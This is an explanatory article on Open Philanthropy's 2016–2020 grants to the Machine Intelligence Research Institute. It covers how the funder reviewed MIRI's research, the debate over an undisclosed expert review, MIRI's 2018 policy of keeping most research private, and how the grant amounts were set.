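# Open Philanthropy's 2017–2020 grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funding of undisclosed research

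## What did Open Philanthropy think of MIRI before 2017?

Open Philanthropy was an organisation that made grants mainly on behalf of two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Between 2017 and 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.1 million in grants to MIRI, although it had studied MIRI's research closely in 2016 and largely doubted its value. In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new results. The grants therefore raise the general question of whether a funder should pay for research that outsiders cannot read.

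### The funder, the grantee and the grants

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it had by then helped the couple give more than $4 billion. Its staff speak of "recommending" grants because, from mid-2015, most of the money was held in a donor-advised fund, and the organisation housing that fund legally had the final decision.

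Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For some years the institute mostly wrote about the dangers of AI and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Its agenda, which it calls Agent Foundations, was mathematical work on how an idealised reasoning system should think, decide and reason about itself. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, closer to present-day machine learning. Its budget was then about $2 million a year.

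The two organisations already knew each other well. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, and several public exchanges followed. Open Philanthropy wrote in its write-up of the 2016 grant that informal conversations with MIRI had helped persuade it to begin investigating AI risk.

Four general support grants followed, which funded the organisation as a whole rather than a named project. The dates and amounts come from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry for 2016 and Open Philanthropy's pages of the same title for the later years.

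| Award date | Amount | Term | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Nick Beckstead (lead investigator), with Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Nick Beckstead (grant investigator) |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |

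The grants of 2017–2020 total $14,106,250, excluding a separate $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. MIRI (2019) announced the 2019 grant as $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added the rest that November. Good Ventures supplied $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with him and other funders covered the sum (MIRI, 2020).

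### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy called its method hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the chance of a few very large successes. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the idea with two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one.

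In the 2016 essay that set out this method, Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. If staff had to picture the public write-up while weighing a grant, they might avoid good grants that were complicated to justify. They therefore made the decision first, based on an internal memo, and other staff later turned the memo into a public page. Readers would often finish the page unsure whether the decision was right, but they could expect to learn the main pros and cons, the most important premises, the process, and what they might do to reach their own view. In the same essay, Open Philanthropy favoured backing strong leaders with few or no conditions.

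Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process, explained the limits on one employee's judgment in a March 2017 update to *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Under the "50/40/10 rule", senior staff must understand and support the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, senior staff need only be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer may make the last 10% of grants without meeting either standard, subject to basic checks that the grant creates no risk for the funder.

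Under this rule, senior staff trust their own programme officers, which is different from taking a grantee's research on faith. Open Philanthropy's pages on the MIRI grants do not assign any of them to one of these classes. The rule also appeared in writing only after the 2016 grant, which got far more scrutiny than a discretionary grant would have needed. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved towards asking grantees for something outsiders can inspect. It tries to fund only those with clear goals and "legible outputs", a requirement absent from the 2016 essay.

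### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, its problems did not always belong to an established subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess them. Open Philanthropy therefore centered its review on individual pieces of work.

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request the selection leaned towards newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. This also kept out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's own advisers. The five were:

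- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own
- "Optimal Predictors", an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- "Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor
- an unpublished result on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

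All the papers except Fallenstein and Kumar's concern what MIRI calls logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin will land heads, but does badly with uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The definition of π fixes every digit, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must give each candidate for a distant digit a probability of 0 or 1. A real reasoner who has not done the calculation would sensibly give each a probability of one in ten. "Inductive Coherence" gives a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations, so that two claims known to exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The "Asymptotic Convergence" paper gives a method for learning from observed patterns, such as those in the digits of π. The simple methods for these two tasks turned out to conflict,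 and logical induction was MIRI's attempt to do both.

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Beckstead described the division of work in an email to MIRI, which Soares later published. The external reviewers were to judge the results' reasoning, novelty and difficulty, and their significance for understanding reasoning. The advisers were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would help with AI risk.

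No external reviewer saw logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy instead learned of it through a private, in-person presentation in 2016 to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote reviews of it.

Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked with its staff many times. Beckstead asked about management, staffing and budget. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the external reviews of the three finished papers and the reviews by advisers who agreed to publication.

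Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its Agent Foundations agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Some advisers thought versions of the agenda could be quite valuable if pursued well, but the advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years.

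Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The Fallenstein and Kumar paper was the clear exception, because its external reviewer suggested that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Reviewers disagreed about Kosoy's draft. Open Philanthropy likened the reviewed output as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the lack of supervision mattered, because a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

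Open Philanthropy published these conclusions without most of the argument for them. It promised to add the details of its evaluation to the write-up later but has not done so. The public reviews give some of the missing reasoning. One adviser expected real AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and so doubted that paradoxes about proof systems reasoning about themselves would matter much in practice. An external reviewer thought the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper added very little to what was known.

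### Why $500,000 and not $1.5 million a year

Open Philanthropy had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against the grant mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations. It also worried about the staff's very limited hands-on experience of machine learning, and believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream AI researchers off the whole subject.

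Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it doubted the negative verdict on MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and people clearly qualified to judge its work were hard to find. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, which is some reason to suspect the others were missing something. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, since traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. The new machine learning agenda might also go better, though reviewers had barely looked at it because so little of it existed.

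The remaining reasons for a grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. It had also helped other researchers and given early backing to two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. A grant would probably bring more people into a neglected field, including people inclined to look for ways standard approaches could fail. Finally, MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should get something for it, though it said this would not justify the full amount.

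Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, largely to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet its full needs. It expected to offer similar amounts to higher-end academics in the field, but said it did not rate MIRI's research alone as highly as theirs. So from the beginning, the grant rested heavily on considerations that did not depend on MIRI's papers, and Open Philanthropy's view of the papers was the main reason the grant was not larger.

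### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable, but said that some of the disagreements needed a longer conversation. Its main reply was that "Inductive Coherence" and the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper had led directly to logical induction, and that reviewers who saw the two papers on their own had missed why they mattered.

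MIRI had also told the funder in advance that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, published the forecasts he had sent to Beckstead. He gave an 8% chance that an external reviewer would call the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper good, and 20% for "Inductive Coherence". Yudkowsky's comments, also written beforehand, explain that good work might look slight because he expected the useful ideas in AI safety to have very simple cores, the kind that make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that."

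If MIRI was right about this, the reviews were weak evidence. An unimpressed reviewer counts against progress only to the extent that this reaction is more likely without progress than with it, and MIRI claimed that the two probabilities were close. But the argument also removes the most obvious way for MIRI to show an outsider that it *had* made progress. It is also harder to apply to Dewey, who had far more time than the reviewers did, in a process that still left Open Philanthropy unconvinced. Open Philanthropy accepted that MIRI had made the prediction, but replied that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

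The forecasts were good but not perfect. Soares gave only a 10% chance of a "good" external review for the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, which was the best received. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. One external reviewer found problems in the proof of its main theorem and wrote that its validity could not be established as it stood, but suspected the proof was fixable. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

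The deeper disagreement was about AI, and Soares explains it better than the grant write-up does. He agreed with the advisers that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he was much more pessimistic than they were about making such systems safe without that understanding, and he thought it was easier for basic research to change which kind of AI comes first. Someone who accepts both views has good reason to fund mathematics that looks remote from deep learning, which someone who rejects them will consider irrelevant however well MIRI does it.

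### The condition for renewal

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year, partly because steady support would help MIRI plan. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. To renew then, it wrote, it would probably want one of three things: a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" that Agent Foundations mattered for AI risk, impressive work under the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. The third condition is broad. Elsewhere in the same write-up, Open Philanthropy set a stricter standard, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research itself was valuable.

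## Why did Open Philanthropy increase its support in 2017?

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 rate, and the increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected. The main new evidence was a favourable review of one MIRI result, by a researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name.

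### The stated reasons

The review concerned logical induction. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the funder called it "very positive" and described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher who met three criteria:

- the reviewer was interested in AI safety
- at least one of the funder's close advisers rated the reviewer as outstanding
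- the machine learning community generally thought so too.

Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted this description as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it would not normally make such a grant to a lab because of one review, but this review counted for more because it added to the 2016 case for supporting MIRI, especially MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, shared values with the funder, distinctive perspective and history in the field.

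The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about how others would interpret a large grant to MIRI. In 2016 it had made few grants in this area, so a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By late 2017 it had made several more.

After weighing its advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy was still "skeptical" of the value of MIRI's research. But it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Such a chance can be enough to justify a grant from a funder that practises hits-based giving.

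It is less clear that the review met the conditions Open Philanthropy had set in 2016 for support beyond two years. A good review of one result is evidence that MIRI could do the mathematics well, but that alone doesn't show that Agent Foundations mattered for AI risk. The three-year grant also ran past the planned two-year reassessment.

### Half of the budget

Open Philanthropy now aimed to fund about half of MIRI's annual budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, and the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's funding, to keep the organisation from becoming too dependent on it. It was open to giving more if MIRI could spend more and other donors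 increased their giving to match.

MIRI's plans soon exceeded the estimate. MIRI (2017) expected to spend about $1.9 million that year, $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 if hiring went well. The grant would then cover about 45% of the 2018 budget and 36% of the 2019 budget. MIRI wanted to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and to explore new research directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. The favourable review was about a piece of mathematics, so it was relevant to these new directions only through what it suggested about the people at MIRI.

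### Logical induction

MIRI released its logical induction paper in September 2016, so it was public by the time of the 2017 grant. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities over time.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) bases its standard for good probabilities on stock trading. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 50% today, anyone can buy or sell its shares today for 50 cents. Very roughly, the algorithm meets the standard if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The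 standard covers only strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, meaning the work does not grow too fast as the problem gets bigger.

If the algorithm priced every claim of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could sell shares in all of them and, as far as anyone can tell, would have to pay out $1 on only about one in ten. The trader would gain 40 cents a share on average and could keep doing so indefinitely. To prevent this, the algorithm has to settle on a price near 10 cents for any digit that nobody has had time to compute.

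Many other properties follow from the same standard. For example, if one statement implies another, the first cannot end up with a higher probability than the second. But these guarantees apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long the probabilities may take to become good. Someone could therefore admire the theorem and still doubt that it would help make a real AI system safe.

### Dewey's doubts

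Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy took roughly that view of the wider research programme. Earlier in 2017 he had published an essay on "highly reliable agent design", the part of Agent Foundations that includes logical uncertainty.

Dewey set out MIRI's case as he understood it. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough. Developers therefore need a satisfying account of how such a system should reason before they design it. Without one, they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic.

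He agreed with much of this, including that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would cause a catastrophe. But he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or fix a real one. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general reasoner, was very similar to MIRI's work but did not seem to have been useful in this way. Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He considered the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents.

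Dewey estimated that if the research reached maturity and little other alignment work took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of would leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

He also counted it against the research that so few AI researchers strongly supported it. He was not sure how many advocates would change his mind, and said it would depend largely on who they were and what they said about their interest. This helps explain why one enthusiastic reviewer could matter so much later that year.

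A 10% chance of a very large benefit roughly fits Open Philanthropy's wording in October. But Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that people would find out if it was more important than it looked, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. He did not argue for expansion, and described himself as "ambivalent" about paying for more capacity.

### What Open Philanthropy was trusting

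Open Philanthropy relied on one expert's judgement of a public paper, and it trusted MIRI's staff because of what it already knew about them. The staff's reputation could influence even a sceptic like Dewey. He wrote in his essay that, after five years of conversations with them, he thought it would be a mistake to assign a probability as low as 1% to their views being closer to the truth than his own.

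Outsiders could read the paper but not the review, so they had to trust Open Philanthropy's choice of reviewer and its summary of what the reviewer thought.

In February 2018, a philosopher of science who posts as Dunja objected to how Open Philanthropy had chosen whom to fund. She was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's time and money, and was willing to assume that AI safety deserved funding. Dunja had written to Open Philanthropy to ask what criteria it had used. It answered that its assessment was "based largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning", and that it did not have permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's identity. MIRI did not answer her.

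### Was the explanation too short?

Dunja pointed out that the new grant was more than seven times the size of the old one but had a far shorter explanation. Ben Pace, who defended the grant, replied that nearly all the reasons were already in the 2016 write-up and that the new page only had to cover what had changed. He also noted that the yearly amount was only 2.5 times as large.

Pace was right about the rate, but Dunja's other comparison looks worse for the grant in yearly terms. She compared the $3.75 million with the European Research Council's starting grants of about €1.5 million, which she said can support a team of five for five years. That is €300,000 a year, around a quarter of MIRI's figure before converting currencies, although MIRI's grant supported a whole organisation. The sum was not unusual among Open Philanthropy's own AI grants. In an exchange preserved in *All of Dunja's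 Comments + Replies*, the forum user kbog mentioned $5.6 million for a group at Berkeley and $30 million for OpenAI.

The 2016 write-up is a weaker defence than Pace suggested. It contained a case for funding MIRI, but Open Philanthropy used that case to justify $500,000 and explained in the same document why it would not give more. The argument for the larger sum therefore depended heavily on the review, which outsiders could not read.

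When kbog objected that peer reviewers are normally anonymous, Dunja answered that her problem was that she couldn't read the report. Open Philanthropy could hardly have published it without the reviewer's permission. But it had published anonymised reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016, so it could have asked at the outset for a publishable version. It is not publicly known whether it did.

Another commenter, whose position was between the two, thought Open Philanthropy should keep its approach and not adopt expert panels, but said that a general policy of not justifying everything in writing did not settle whether it had been open enough about this grant. It had explained a much smaller grant in far more detail the year before, and little seemed to have changed since. This seems the fairest criticism of the write-up, because a funder can accept that some good grants are hard to explain and still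 report basic facts such as how many people it consulted.

Pace later suggested, and Dunja agreed, that she was asking why people acted as though outsiders could know the funder's strategy was good, not claiming to know that it was bad. Pace's own confidence came mainly from other things he had seen of Open Philanthropy, such as its hiring, published research and willingness to admit changes of mind. He said that a grant and its write-up were often not enough to persuade him to donate to the recipient.

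### MIRI's publications

Dunja also thought MIRI had published too little. She had found no journal article since 2015, and the logical induction paper had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Other commenters replied that computer scientists often value conference papers at least as highly as journal articles. They pointed to a 2016 paper at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference, and to a version of the logical induction work at a smaller one in 2017. Dunja corrected her post to mention five conference papers from 2016, though she suspected that some were really technical reports. She still considered a few papers in two or three years a poor return. One commenter had once roughly compared MIRI with computer scientists in Norway, who produced about half a paper to one paper per person a year, and found that MIRI's output was about the same.

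MIRI had a modest record of peer-reviewed work, which gave little support for the grant but did not rule it out. A funder looking for rare large successes would care more about whether one of the papers was exceptional, and Open Philanthropy had its reviewer's opinion on that.

### Panels, open calls and milestones

Dunja proposed a more conventional process, in which Open Philanthropy would publish the questions it wanted answered, invite any research group to apply, and have a panel of experts compare the applications. It would then pay in stages, with later payments depending on results, and might split the money between two groups. Open Philanthropy published no research milestones for the 2017 grant, and the condition MIRI reported was about fundraising.

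Pace thought an open call would backfire because existing teams would describe their current work in the funder's terms, making it harder to build the new field that Open Philanthropy wanted. He liked stating exact questions and five-year goals, but said that nobody in AI alignment yet agreed on them. He would have expected an expert panel for a grant in an established area of machine learning, but argued that no suitable class of experts existed for MIRI's work.

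Dunja replied that a field still has some standards when its members disagree. Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Wegener was too confident, and his theory had serious problems, but she thought other scientists could have seen that it was worth pursuing. Experts can judge whether an idea is promising, as distinct from whether it is true, while the evidence is still poor.

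Pace's argument is also hard to reconcile with the grant itself. If machine learning researchers could not judge MIRI's work, the opinion of one outstanding machine learning researcher should not have influenced Open Philanthropy much. It is reasonable to reply that such a researcher can judge a paper's technical quality but not its importance for AI risk, but then several such researchers could have judged the technical quality. Another commenter said the way to assess a long shot like MIRI was to ask a trusted and knowledgeable researcher whether the effort looked sensible, and Dunja asked why the funder should not ask two or three.

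### The value of a second review

To see why the number of reviewers matters, suppose that five people independently review a weak piece of work, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly praising it. A funder who asked all five would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one who praised it.

Suppose a reviewer praises strong work 60% of the time and weak work 20% of the time, and the work has a 10% chance of being strong before any reviews. Praise from one reviewer chosen in advance raises that chance to 25%. If a reader knows only that at least one of five independent reviewers praised the work, the chance rises to just 14%, because at least one of the five would probably have praised it even if it were weak.

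These numbers are invented and don't measure how accurate Open Philanthropy's reviewer was. Someone of that standing may be wrong much less than 20% of the time. Open Philanthropy also knew whom it had asked and took its advisers' doubts into account. Readers of the grant page cannot make the same allowance, because the number of people consulted for this grant is not public. At least two others, Christiano and Dewey, reviewed logical induction in 2016.

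A second reviewer would have helped most if Open Philanthropy had picked them without knowing their opinion and had not shown them the first review. With the same invented numbers, a second favourable review would raise the chance that the work is strong from 25% to 50%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 14%. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers shared blind spots, so the better choice would have been someone the funder's close advisers had not recommended.

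## Why did the grants grow after MIRI stopped publishing most of its research?

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Over the next 15 months Open Philanthropy awarded it two more general support grants totaling about $10.4 million, almost three-quarters of the total for 2017–2020. Open Philanthropy explained how it set the amounts, but not what it thought of the private research. MIRI's rapid growth accounts for some of the increase, and the rest came from the votes of a committee whose reasons are not public.

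### The nondisclosure policy

Soares announced the policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default" research, in a long post about MIRI's strategy. Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing potentially dangerous work (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

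MIRI had been cautious before. Anna Salamon, one of its board members, recalled that it had tried to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it. But its default had still been to publish, and now staff needed a reason to release a result.

The policy covered most of MIRI's research, including much of its mathematical work, but MIRI was most guarded about a programme it had begun in 2017. Soares described it only in general terms and said MIRI would not release the technical details "anytime soon". The programme's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks through repeated small adjustments. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly useful but easier to understand and to direct at a chosen goal. It also hoped to make parts of an AI system's thinking transparent and to experiment with deeper alignment problems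 than any yet studied in software.

He called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He expected most outsiders to find the work academically interesting but of no practical use. He warned that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either.

This description gave Open Philanthropy little reason to drop its earlier doubts. In 2016 its advisers had thought MIRI's research especially unlikely to help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. The same objection applies to a search for an alternative to deep learning's basic method, unless one shares MIRI's view that systems built on today's principles will be too opaque to align.

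### What stayed public

MIRI still published some research. Shortly before the announcement, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had published "Embedded Agency", which presents the Agent Foundations agenda as several approaches to one difficulty. Nobody knew how to describe good reasoning for a system that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and can reason about or change itself. A real AI system would be in this position, but textbook models usually treat a decision-maker as separate from its surroundings, like a person playing a video game.

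In 2019 MIRI researchers and outside collaborators published "Risks from Learned Optimization", about how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. MIRI (2019) said it was very happy with the research the paper had prompted elsewhere. MIRI's public work in 2020 included two new mathematical frameworks, one for describing agents and one for reasoning when none of the possibilities under consideration is exactly right.

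MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) described the institute's public work as "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole, so a funder could read all of that work but could not safely judge MIRI by it.

The policy also led MIRI to stop predicting its research progress, which had been a small way to hold it accountable. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in five areas of Agent Foundations, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. Judged on published work, MIRI fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But MIRI said more of the research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so the scores were not a good measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not easily foresee what it would disclose.

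### Soares's reasons

Soares said he was trying to convey what he believed, not to give an argument that would persuade any rational person to adopt the same policy. He gave four main reasons:

- **Haste.** MIRI wanted to understand alignment before anyone built dangerously capable AI. It expected to get there faster if staff spent their time on research instead of on explaining and defending their intuitions.
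- **Half-formed ideas.** Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's work was at best at the stage of Faraday's notes, and few people outside MIRI were using its published theories anyway.
- **Freer thinking.** Researchers who worried that an insight might also make AI more powerful tended to "flinch away" from it. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared, they reported thinking more freely.
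- **Capabilities.** A good theory of alignment might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe.

Two analogies explain the last reason. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large any rounding error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and if alignment theory is like that, MIRI should publish as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot pick out pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out where an insight led. He accepted that publishing would be less dangerous if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how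 close it was.

The evidence that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in private consisted of their own reports, including Soares's. People plausibly do brainstorm better in private, but it is much harder to know whether their ideas are better without outside criticism, which is one of the usual ways to find out.

Most of these reasons are much stronger objections to publishing than to a confidential review. A private presentation takes less time than a paper, and a careful reviewer can keep dangerous ideas private. MIRI had already given one in 2016, when it showed logical induction to Dewey and Christiano before releasing it. The main exception is the need for freer thinking, because researchers might hold back if they expected a funder's adviser to look at their notes. But Soares wanted to be able to share particular findings with selected groups, so the policy did not rule out showing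 the work to Open Philanthropy.

### The costs he conceded

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less scientific feedback, and would do less to speed up other people's work. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Donors would find it harder to know whether MIRI's work was worth supporting, so MIRI would have more trouble raising money.

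MIRI planned to offset some of the recruitment problem, and Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers down. He expected MIRI to bear the policy's other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were among the reasons MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, and he thought it could accept them now partly because money had become less of a constraint.

Open Philanthropy was still paying MIRI $1.25 million a year under its 2017 grant when Soares wrote about the policy. MIRI could not easily have taken the risk of withholding its research if it had depended entirely on persuading new donors, so the policy made it more important to have a large funder that already knew MIRI. The policy seems to have hurt fundraising. MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, and several donors raised the policy with MIRI afterward. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser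 Review* (2020) also lists other possible causes of the shortfall, such as lower cryptocurrency prices.

### The committee

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it decided the size of its grants to MIRI. One programme officer had previously made a recommendation. The decision now went to the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* sets out the procedure without naming the members:

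1. The organisations submitted materials, which the members reviewed.
2. The members met to discuss them, including how much more money each organisation could use.
3. Each member voted on how to divide a set budget among several organisations, and could vote to save some of it for later.
4. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the final amounts.

Averaging the committee members' preferred amounts gives an enthusiast more influence than a majority vote would. Suppose four of five members would give an organisation $1 million and the fifth would give it $6 million. The average is $2 million, twice what most of the committee wanted. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgment, in keeping with hits-based giving. But it makes a grant harder to explain, because the final figure may not be what any member argued for. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's grants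 reflected broad agreement or one or two very high votes.

Open Philanthropy said it wanted a committee because it had struggled to judge the right size for its grants as these organisations grew. It had also found it particularly hard to understand each one well enough to oversee it sufficiently, given how much of their funding it supplied. It admitted that it was not providing the "accountability, oversight and vetting" that it would ideally like to, and it believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were.

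These admissions were about a group of organisations, not MIRI in particular. Open Philanthropy had investigated MIRI unusually thoroughly in 2016, but that was before the new research programme. A donor who took the 2019 grant as a sign that experts had examined MIRI's current work would have made the mistake that Open Philanthropy described.

Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment. It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

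### How much the grants grew

The committee's first round of grants, awarded three months after MIRI's announcement, included $2,112,500 for MIRI over two years. By MIRI's count, this grant and the final payment from the 2017 grant raised Open Philanthropy's yearly support from $1.4 million in 2018 (including $150,000 for the retraining project) to about $2.31 million in 2019. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added another $540,000.

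The February 2020 grant of $7,703,750 was MIRI's largest ever. With the second half of the original 2019 grant, it brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, which MIRI estimated was roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. Karnofsky later added to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) that Moskovitz and Tuna had covered Delo's share after he faced legal charges.

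The table compares this support with MIRI's own figures for its spending.

| Year | Support from Open Philanthropy | MIRI's spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.4 million | Just over $3.75 million | 37% |
| 2019 | About $2.31 million, before the November addition | Around $6 million | 38% |
| 2020 | $4.38 million | Slightly above $7.4 million | 59% |
| 2021 | $4.38 million (planned) | $6–7.5 million (forecast) | 58–73% |

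If Open Philanthropy paid the whole November addition in 2019, its share that year was about 47%.

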